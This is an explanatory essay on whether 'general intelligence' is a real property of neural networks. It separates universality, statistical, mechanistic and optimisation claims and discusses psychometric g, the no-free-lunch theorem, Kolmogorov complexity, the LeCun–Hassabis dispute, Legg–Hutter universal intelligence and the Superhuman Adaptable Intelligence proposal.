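# Is General Intelligence a Real Property of Neural Networks? The Arguments and the Evidence

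## What the question means

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such networks, and people often call one "more generally intelligent" than another. The phrase comes from psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and proposed a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks have anything equivalent, partly because the phrase covers at least four separate claims.

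### Weights, tasks and scores

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. Each connection between units has a weight, which sets how much one unit's output affects the next. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

A network with two weights can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight as the horizontal position and the other as the vertical. Similarly, a network with *d* weights is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, where *d* is in the billions for current language models. This space of all possible weight settings is called parameter space. Researchers write a point in it as θ, and training moves θ through the space step by step.

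The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the two stages in which developers usually train a network. In pretraining, they feed the network a huge and varied collection of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad information but no particular use. In post-training, they adapt the base model's weights. They may train it further on examples from one field, such as radiological images, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

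A task is any kind of problem on which someone can grade the network's answers, such as school arithmetic or repairing faulty code. A benchmark is a fixed set of such problems with a rule for marking them. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The network's mark is its score, which depends on the weights because the answers do. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) write the score as a function *s*(θ), which takes a point in parameter space and returns a number. With *M* tasks there are *M* such functions, *s*₁(θ) to *s*ₘ(θ).

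Networks from different developers usually differ in the number and arrangement of their weights, so they are points in different parameter spaces. Their scores can still be compared, but no series of small weight changes turns one network into the other. The score also depends on things other than θ. A commercial product may combine several networks with web search and other software, and many current systems produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A developer can raise the score by allowing more of this, without changing any weights. *s*(θ) is therefore well defined only when the tools, instructions and computing time are fixed.

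### When one number can replace many

Anyone can average *M* scores. Suppose network A scores 90 on arithmetic and 10 on translation, while network B scores 10 and 90. Both average 50, and the average conceals everything a user would want to know. For one number to replace the *M* scores, it must be possible to work back from that number to each of them. In symbols, there must be a single quantity *G*(θ) and a set of curves *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, none of which ever slopes downward, such that for every task *j*

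*s*ⱼ(θ) = *f*ⱼ(*G*(θ)).

This is the same as requiring that no two tasks rank any pair of networks in opposite orders. Networks A and B violate this condition, so no choice of *G* works for them.

Real scores never meet the condition exactly, so in practice researchers add an error term for each task and measure how large the errors are. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each network one value and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark to convert that value into an expected score. The differences between the expected and actual scores are the part of performance that the single value doesn't capture.

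Whether the condition holds depends largely on which networks are compared. It cannot hold across all of parameter space, because some parameter settings do well on one task and badly on all the others. The interesting question is whether it holds for the much smaller set of settings that developers reach through training.

Psychologists approach the same problem through correlations, and Krakauer applies their definitions to AI. In a table with a row for each network and a column for each benchmark, the scores show a positive manifold if every pair of columns is positively correlated. The general factor is then the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that captures the most variation between networks.

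This sum can capture little of the variation in scores even when there is a positive manifold. If every pair of *M* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the general factor accounts for a share (1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)/*M* of the variation. With ten benchmarks and *r* = 0.9, the share is 91%. With *r* = 0.2, every correlation is still positive, but the share is 28%, and someone who knew only the general factor would know rather little about any particular score.

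### Four claims under one phrase

The universality claim is that some system could do well on every mathematically possible problem, including problems no person would ever pose. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, questions whether even humans are general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has answered similar arguments by saying they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence.

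The statistical claim is far more modest. It is that, across many trained networks, those that do better on one task tend to do better on most others. This is a claim about a population of networks, and testing it requires only a table of their scores.

The mechanistic claim is that a network uses the same internal mechanism for much of its computation on most tasks. This could be true even if no other network existed.

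The optimisation claim holds that training can raise one quantity that improves performance on nearly all tasks at once, including tasks the network was not trained on. In the notation above, training can move the network from θ to a new point θ′ where *s*ⱼ(θ′) exceeds *s*ⱼ(θ) for nearly every *j*. This claim matters most to developers and forecasters, because it bears on whether progress on one kind of work brings progress on the rest.

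### How the claims come apart

Imagine ten tasks that have nothing in common, so that training on any one of them leaves the other nine scores unchanged. A developer produces a series of networks and trains each one separately on every task. Some networks get a large budget and some a small one, but within each network the developer spreads the effort almost evenly. Write the effort on task *j* as *E* + *u*ⱼ, where *E* is the general level for that network and *u*ⱼ is a small deviation, independent from task to task. If scores rise in proportion to effort, the correlation between any two tasks is

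Var(*E*) / (Var(*E*) + Var(*u*)),

where Var stands for the variance across the series of networks. Let *E* vary three times as widely as *u*, measured in standard deviations. The correlation is then 9/10, and by the formula given earlier the general factor accounts for 91% of the variation. An analyst with only the score table would report an almost perfect general factor. Yet the developer cannot raise the ten scores together except by paying for each of them. The statistical claim is true and the optimisation claim is false.

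Other combinations are possible. Suppose every network contains the same part for reading written instructions, and it works equally well in all of them. Removing it would ruin performance on every task given in words, as the mechanistic claim predicts. But the part could not explain why one network outscores another, because they all have the same one, and training it further would not raise any scores, because it already works. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about people: a perfect explanation of how they solve arithmetic problems could still fail to explain why some are better at it than others.

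The optimisation claim might also be true even if the mechanistic one is false. If broad training improves hundreds of small mechanisms, and each new task uses a different few, scores on untrained tasks would rise even though no single mechanism is used in most of those tasks.

### A summary or a cause

The statistical claim raises an older question about what a general factor is. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate it with two examples. In the first, a factor analysis (the family of methods that extracts general factors) of readings from mediocre thermometers in many places yields temperature, a real physical quantity that causes the readings. In the second, an economic index also compresses many figures into one, but it is computed from companies' results and does not cause them. Psychologists call the first kind of factor "reflective" and the second "formative".

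In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) frame the question as whether *g* causes test performance or results from it, and they criticize their field for repeatedly mistaking statistical models for psychological theories. *g* is well established as a statistic, but its existence as a thing in the brain is a hypothesis. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* describes this hypothesis as one interpretation of the positive manifold.

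Some theories explain the positive correlations between tests without a single general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues favour mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow, as vocabulary and reasoning do. Their model has no single source of ability, since each ability has its own upper limit and the limits are uncorrelated, but it still produces positive correlations. In the simplest case, where every interaction is equally strong, it implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a model in which one underlying cause affects every test equally, so that pattern alone could not distinguish the two models, however many test scores were collected.

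The inference from correlation to cause is, if anything, weaker for neural networks than for people. Krakauer points out that AI models are not independent draws from a population, whereas test-takers in a psychological study roughly are. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models tend to be better at everything. Most language models also train on overlapping text from the internet, and developers tune them with known benchmarks in mind. Any of these could produce a positive manifold without a shared mechanism. But researchers can run experiments on a network that they could never run on a person. They can copy it, retrain the copy on one task, change its weights at random or switch parts of it off, and then measure every score again.

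### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the finding that one dimension captures much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, and doing so makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities.

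The imaginary developer with ten unrelated tasks lives in the contingent world. Epoch AI concedes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. The practical difference is that in the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and general progress continues only as long as they fund it.

Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions have not leaked into training data. Scores on it should follow the general factor in the deep world but not in the contingent world, where nobody would have paid to develop that ability. The test is hard to run because outsiders do not know what developers put into training and so cannot tell what is unusual for a given model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

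The two worlds are extremes, and the truth could lie between them. Networks might have a few broad abilities, for example, or gains on one task might extend to related tasks but fade on less similar ones. Gan and Isola pose a narrower version of the question, about networks whose weights are close to those of one trained network. If many copies of that network each had small random changes made to their weights, some might do better than the original across the range of tasks, or each might gain on one task and lose on others. The first outcome would fit the deep world better and the second the contingent one, though only for networks with weights close to the original's.

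### What would count as evidence

Each claim needs its own kind of observation, and support for one does not carry over to the next.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | A proof that one learning method can do well on every possible problem | A proof that any method's gains on some problems come with matching losses on others |
| Statistical | Positive correlations between nearly all pairs of benchmarks across many networks, with one dimension accounting for most of the variation | Many correlations near or below zero, or several dimensions of similar size |
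| Mechanistic | Switching off one small part of a network harms nearly all tasks, and harms them far more than switching off random parts of equal size | Switching off different parts harms different tasks and leaves the rest intact |
| Optimisation | Training on some tasks raises scores on nearly all others, including dissimilar ones absent from training | Gains stop at the trained tasks and their close relatives, or other scores fall |

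The mechanistic row needs some care because a component that reads instructions can be necessary for every task yet contribute little to solving any of them. The claim predicts that damaging the component will harm performance on every task, but a researcher would also have to show what the component contributes to solving the problems. The optimisation row depends heavily on the condition "absent from training", which outsiders can rarely check for commercial models. Experiments in which researchers control the training data are therefore stronger evidence on that claim than score tables, even when the networks are much smaller.

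## Mathematical arguments about learning every possible task

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Hassabis quarrelled publicly over the universality claim in December 2025. On The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode of 15 December, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are "extremely general", and drew his distinction between general and universal intelligence in the same reply.

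Hassabis granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He added that the architecture of a general system could still, in theory, learn anything a computer can compute. LeCun has argued for some years, by counting the possible tasks, that a brain can perform only a small fraction of them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

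David Wolpert published the no free lunch theorem in 1996, and he and William Macready published a related one about search methods in 1997. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates Wolpert's result for problems with yes/no answers. A learner is any rule that takes labelled examples and returns a guess for every other input. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every learner is 50% accurate on inputs it has not seen.

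A small example shows why. Suppose the world contains only three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and each is a possible function. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. The table compares two learners. The "copier" repeats the label of A and B if they agree and guesses yes if they differ. The "contrarian" always guesses the opposite of the copier.

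| Label of A | Label of B | True label of C | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
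| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases. Any other learner would do the same, because exactly two functions fit any given labels for A and B, and those two functions give C different labels. More data would not help, because even with known labels for 999,999 of a million inputs, two functions would still fit, and any learner would be right about the last label in half the cases.

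The result depends on giving all eight functions equal weight. This is equivalent to choosing each label by tossing a coin, so the labels of A and B carry no information about C. If instead the two functions that give every input the same label have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each, inputs are more likely to share a label. The same copier is then right with probability 2/3, and the same contrarian with probability 1/3.

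Another version of the theorem, which Goldblum and colleagues take from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, needs no weighting. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly but a different learner would do perfectly. In the three-input world, we can construct such a task by making the true label for C the opposite of what the learner would guess. This version refutes the universality claim, since a single failure shows that a learner cannot do well on everything, but it does not show whether anyone would ever encounter that task.

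Both versions apply to language models in two ways. First, training is a learning method, so the theorem covers it. Second, a network with fixed weights can still learn in a limited sense, when a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and asks for the next answer. For any weights θ, the network is a fixed rule that turns such examples into guesses, and there must be tasks on which that rule fails.

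### Why real problems are different

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems have structure that coin tosses lack, and they measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of all binary strings of a given length, at most one in 2^(*k* − 1) has a program at least *k* bits shorter than itself. For *k* = 20, that is about one in 500,000.

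Someone who picks a dataset at random, with every dataset equally likely, will therefore almost certainly get one that is incompressible. To check whether real datasets are incompressible too, the researchers used trained networks to compress their labels. If a network assigns probabilities to the possible labels, a file can use short codes for the likely ones and long codes for the rest. The total compressed size is the length of those codes plus the length of a description of the network. The description is stored only once, so on a large enough dataset any network that beats random guessing makes the total smaller than the uncompressed labels. The labels of most of the tables they tried shrank well below their uncompressed size, and so did those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

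They also proved the converse, that if the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, no network of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on its own training set. Learning fails in Wolpert's setting, where every possible task is weighted equally, because there is nothing to learn.

Structure in the data helps only a learner that tends to find it, so the researchers looked for a preference for simple functions, or simplicity bias, in several kinds of network. In one experiment, they used tables of data from unrelated fields, such as clicks on advertisements and airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained small networks designed for photographs on these images. The design of such networks relies on neighbouring pixels being related, but the arrangement of pixels was meaningless here. The networks still performed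 well on new rows. An upper limit on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to their actual error.

Another experiment used GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers built number sequences from short formulas that combined addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to the sequence. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

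GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from the text it trained on, so the researchers repeated the exercise with untrained copies of GPT-2, an older model, with random weights. Each copy produced a string of ten binary digits. The researchers measured a string's complexity by the length of its repeating block, which is 1 for 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 for 0, 1, 0, 1. Simple strings appeared exponentially more often than complex ones. Trained copies showed the same preference more strongly.

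This last experiment shows that picking a point in parameter space at random yields a simple function far more often than picking from all functions with equal probability would. Goldblum and colleagues attribute most of this effect to the network's design and little to the training algorithm. The evidence is narrow, though, because repetition in ten-digit strings is only one elementary kind of simplicity, and repetitive output from an untrained network is far from showing that a network can learn chemistry.

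A simple rule can also be hard to learn. A short encryption program turns a string of zeros into output that looks random to anyone without the key. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but no known learner could predict it in a reasonable time. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run many of the short algorithms that would generalise well.

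Goldblum and colleagues argue that a computer can choose the learning method for each problem, although practitioners have often read the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to choose it by hand. If a computer tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best one, then with more than 99% probability, that model's accuracy on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the held-out ones. This procedure is itself a single learner that can be used for many problems. It does not contradict Wolpert's theorem, because if labels were random, the guarantee would still hold but the guaranteed accuracy would be close to 50%.

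### LeCun's counting argument

In an earlier interview (AI Podcast Clips, *Yann LeCun*), LeCun gave what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that human intelligence is specialised. The optic nerve carries signals from the eye to the brain along about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a pattern of a million bits. A visual task with a yes/no answer is a function that assigns yes or no to every such pattern. A brain can compute only a "tiny sliver" of these functions, so LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

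There are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and each can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. Suppose that a quadrillion bits (10^15) would be enough to record everything about a brain that affects its answers. All possible brains of that kind could then compute at most 2^(10^15) functions between them. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, compared with 301,030 digits for the exponent in the total number of functions, so the share of functions these brains could compute is effectively zero.

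LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical device. Anything that fits in a finite space has a finite number of states, so the same calculation gives practically zero for a thermostat, a person, and an imaginary machine that outperforms people at every job. A measure that gives all three the same value cannot show which of them is specialised.

Nearly all of the missing functions are patternless, by the same counting argument that Goldblum and colleagues apply to datasets. The shortest description of such a function is roughly the complete list of its 2^1,000,000 answers, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms to write them on. Nobody could set such a task or mark the answers, and a person who can't perform it isn't lacking anything that people would call intelligence.

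A weaker form of LeCun's argument survives this objection, because some of the missing functions are very simple. For example, a one-line program can compute the rule "yes if the number of active fibres is even", yet nobody can see the answer at a glance. Human vision does well on some simple functions, such as recognising faces, and badly on others. The same may be true of human thought as a whole, which would make it specialised in a meaningful sense. But finding out how specialised it is would require examining tasks that have some structure, and counting all functions reveals almost nothing about those.

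### What a universal computer can learn

Hassabis's argument depends on the difference between what a mind can do at a glance and what it can do with enough time and paper. A person who cannot see whether the number of active fibres is even could still count them one at a time on a printout. Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any other computer can run. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as calling the human brain and AI foundation models (large networks with broad pretraining) "approximate Turing Machines". On this view, their architecture can learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory (and data)".

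The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to learning. Learning a task means finding a program that performs it, and a system that can run every program may still be unable to find the right one. A home computer from the 1980s with unlimited storage, for example, would also be a universal Turing machine. It could translate Finnish if someone loaded a suitable program, but it could not work out that program itself, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

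The search for a rule can be hopeless even when data are plentiful. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound that relates the length of a rule to the number of examples needed to trust it. If a rule can be described in 1,000 bits and fits 100,000 randomly chosen examples, then with 99% probability its error rate on new examples is at most about six percentage points higher than on the old ones. A moderate amount of data is therefore enough to trust a short rule, but the learner first has to find it. There are about 10^30 programs that are 100 bits long, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. Some of the programs would also never finish running, and no general method can identify all of those in advance.

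Neural networks avoid this exhaustive search by improving their weights in small steps. This works if a nearly correct rule scores better than one that is far off. But if the fibres fire at random, a version of the even-number rule that leaves out just one fibre is right only half the time, so a learner can't tell from its score that it is close.

Hassabis's claim therefore depends mostly on his three conditions. With unlimited time and memory, a learner could try every program, but in the three-input world it still could not tell which of the two functions is correct, because both fit the data equally well. Only the label of C would show that, and a learner that needs to see every answer is memorising. Current networks are also not full Turing machines. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers fall short even when they write out intermediate steps, because they can take in only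 a limited length of text. A developer can loosen this limit by giving the system files to write and reread.

Hassabis began by distinguishing general from universal intelligence, and that distinction does not depend on the Turing-machine argument. A system could do well on most problems people face and still fail on nearly all mathematically possible ones. Making this precise, however, requires deciding which problems count and how much weight to give each.

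### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a weighting. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn it into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), with the sum taken over every environment μ in the set *E*.

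Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, such as chess or a game of guessing coin tosses. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The set *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with each extra bit of program.

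Under these weights, a specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in an environment with a 20-bit program, and nothing anywhere else, scores 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Another agent that earns only 0.1, but in an environment with a 10-bit program, scores about a hundred times higher. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its *V* for chess is very high, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is very low.

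The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58, but examiners would not accept that answer. Legg and Hutter replace the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorem with weights that favour simplicity. They also leave out environments that no finite program can describe, since most of these would have little structure for an agent to learn.

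The resulting order is sensible for simple agents. An agent that remembers which actions brought rewards ranks above one that acts at random. An agent with a longer memory ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute *K* in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call Υ "only asymptotically computable" and accept that it does not lead directly to a practical test.

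People may not score especially well on this measure. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the brain processes information from the senses and is "quite specialised", and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher. On this point, the formula supports LeCun more than Hassabis.

Υ is a weighted average, so two agents with opposite strengths can have the same value, just as they can have the same mean of the arithmetic and translation scores. Every agent has a value of Υ, whether its abilities share a common source or are unrelated. The formula is therefore not evidence that a trained network contains anything corresponding to Υ.

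Even the agent with the highest possible Υ is not universal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to no reward forever. If a second environment swaps the two actions, no agent can collect more than half of the available reward on average across the pair, because it has to act before it has learned anything. Both environments are computable and very simple, so the universality claim fails even among simple problems and for an agent with unlimited computing power.

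### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, the universal Turing machine on which the programs run. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because if a translator of *c* bits allows one machine to run the other's programs, switching machines adds at most *c* bits to the complexity of any string. But the formula uses the complexity *K* as an exponent, so a difference of *c* bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^*c*. Even a 100-bit translator, tiny by the standards of ordinary software, allows a factor of about 10^30.

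Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that without a restriction like this, the choice of machine can almost completely reverse the ranking.

They start with AIXI as defined on some ordinary machine and identify its first action. They then construct an environment in which this action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the full reward. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and divide the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weighting meets the formal requirements and corresponds to a legitimate choice of machine. Under this weighting, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any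 agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

A similar construction can give almost any agent a near-maximum score. It takes a policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, and puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no reward once it deviates. Other agents can then gain very little by deviating, so doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

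They do describe the machines in these proofs as "unnatural", but attempts to exclude such machines have not succeeded. One rule would allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Short translators would also not fully prevent distortion. In the construction that favours one policy, the distortion can be strong even when the translator in one direction is only about ten bits long, although the translator in the other direction has to contain a description of the policy. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that his method had no solution.

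The result is much less damaging for prediction than for action. A system that predicts the next symbol in a sequence sees the correct symbol whatever it guessed, so a poor choice of machine leads to only a limited number of extra errors. An agent sees the consequences only of the actions it takes. If its initial weights make every alternative look disastrous, it may never try one and so never discover its mistake. Pretraining on text is prediction, so this particular problem does not apply to it. Goldblum and colleagues' claim about data is also fairly safe, because the labels of a large dataset can be compressed by far more than the length of a translator.

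*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. If that objection is right, the problem goes beyond the choice of machine, because nothing would require the weights to favour simplicity.

### Simple tasks need not be related tasks

The universality claim is false, and Hassabis already concedes this by distinguishing general from universal intelligence. The statistical, mechanistic and optimisation claims are about tasks that people set and networks that developers train, which are a tiny and highly unusual part of everything mathematically possible. A theorem about the average over all functions doesn't limit how scores behave within that part. The no-free-lunch theorem does mean that any learner's gains on some functions are matched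 by equal losses on others, but a network that improves at chemistry, law and translation could have all of those losses on patternless functions that nobody will ever set as tasks.

The simplicity of real problems also doesn't imply that they draw on one ability. Suppose the shortest programs for tasks A and B are each 1,000 bits long. Let *K*(B | A) be the length of the shortest program for B when the program for A is already available. If *K*(B | A) is 100 bits, the tasks share most of their structure, and a learner that has mastered A may already have nine-tenths of what it needs for B. If *K*(B | A) is still 1,000 bits, the tasks share nothing, and the learner has to learn B from scratch. A and B are equally simple in both cases. The first case resembles Epoch AI's deep world, and the second resembles its contingent world.

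Nobody can compute these quantities for real tasks, and a network might fail to exploit even a large overlap. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether chemistry is closer to law than the number of active fibres is to a face.

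## Arguments for one core ability and for many special ones

Even without the universality claim, the tasks people care about could draw on one ability or on many. Much of the debate predates large language models, and its arguments come from evolution, economics and the history of AI. In a February 2026 position paper, Goldfeder and colleagues argue against a single ability. They claim that evolution specialised human intelligence, that limited resources will push AI systems to specialise too, and that researchers should pursue fast learning instead of generality.

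### Magnus Carlsen and the invention of chess

People call humans general because an educated adult can plan, move about, think abstractly and understand what they see, and because a person can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues call both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard, but for machines chess is easier than walking, a contrast AI researchers call Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that walking feels easy to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it.

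Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He has reached the limit of what human training can achieve, yet it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. According to The Decoder, LeCun attributes this to brains lacking the speed and memory to search through possible continuations. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each player, means considering roughly 729 million sequences (30⁶).

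Hassabis granted that Carlsen's memory and time are limited. He found it more remarkable that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the 747 airliner, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Carlsen's losses to chess engines show a limit on how well humans do one task, whereas generality concerns how many tasks they can do. Someone who came second to a specialised machine at every task would still be extremely general. Useful tasks that people cannot learn at all would be better evidence that human intelligence is narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do well, but some blind people learn a usable form of it.

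Hassabis's example of chess also shows little about the range of human thought, because people designed the game for human players, and a game nobody could follow would never have caught on. His example of aircraft is better evidence, because nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics to suit human minds.

### What limited resources imply

Goldfeder and colleagues begin their argument about resources with an extreme case, in which a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks and the amount for each task approaches zero. They add an analogy from ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one.

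Dividing resources like this makes sense only if work on one task doesn't help with the others. If ten tasks each need a 1,000-bit program but have 900 of those bits in common, a system that learns the shared part once needs 900 + 10 × 100 = 1,900 bits, less than twice what a specialist needs for a single task. If the tasks share nothing, it needs 10,000. The number of bits a general system needs therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap, which we can't infer from the fact that resources are finite.

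Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They also cite "negative transfer", in which learning one task worsens performance on another because the network has limited capacity or the tasks push its weights in opposite directions. Only experiments can show which effect is more common.

On any single task, no generalist network can beat the best possible specialist of the same size and design. If θ* is the parameter setting with the highest score *s*ⱼ on task *j*, then *s*ⱼ(θ*) ≥ *s*ⱼ(θ) for every other θ. But this does not show how to find θ*. The best method might begin with broad training, and θ* might also do well on other tasks.

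In practice, general and specialised models also have unequal budgets. A developer can spread the cost of a general model over customers with many different needs, but has to recover the cost of a specialised model from one field. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to eliminate systems poorly matched to their work, but competition could also favour a generalist with a hundred times the budget.

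They concede that a system that folds both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it had specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. Their argument is therefore mainly against the mechanistic claim that one shared mechanism produces most of a network's abilities. It still allows for a single network that does many things well.

### Adaptability as a replacement for generality

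Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Their introduction also mentions the range of tasks a system can learn, but their metric doesn't include it.

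If speed were the only measure, a system that learned noughts and crosses in a second and could learn nothing else would rank high. The definition therefore has to include range as well, which it does with the words "any task humans can do". That scope is wider than in some of the definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) they reject, such as OpenAI's, which covers only "most economically valuable work". Commenters on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had noticed the same tension in LeCun's own remarks. He denied that AGI exists, yet expected machines eventually to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent.

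Ranking systems by how quickly they reach a superhuman level on each task also requires weighting the tasks, since different systems may be quickest at different ones. Goldfeder and colleagues would count only tasks that have utility, but they don't define utility and consider its definition largely separate from their argument. Legg and Hutter's formula had the same problem with its choice of reference machine.

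Alternatively, systems that learn one task quickly might also learn the others quickly, so that a single number for each system predicted all its learning times. That number would be a general factor of learning speed, and SAI would be the same thing as general intelligence.

*T*ⱼ also depends on what the system already knows, since a network that has learned translation needs no time to learn it. The AI researcher François Chollet allows for this by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues call their definition most similar to his, but their metric does not correct for what a system already knows.

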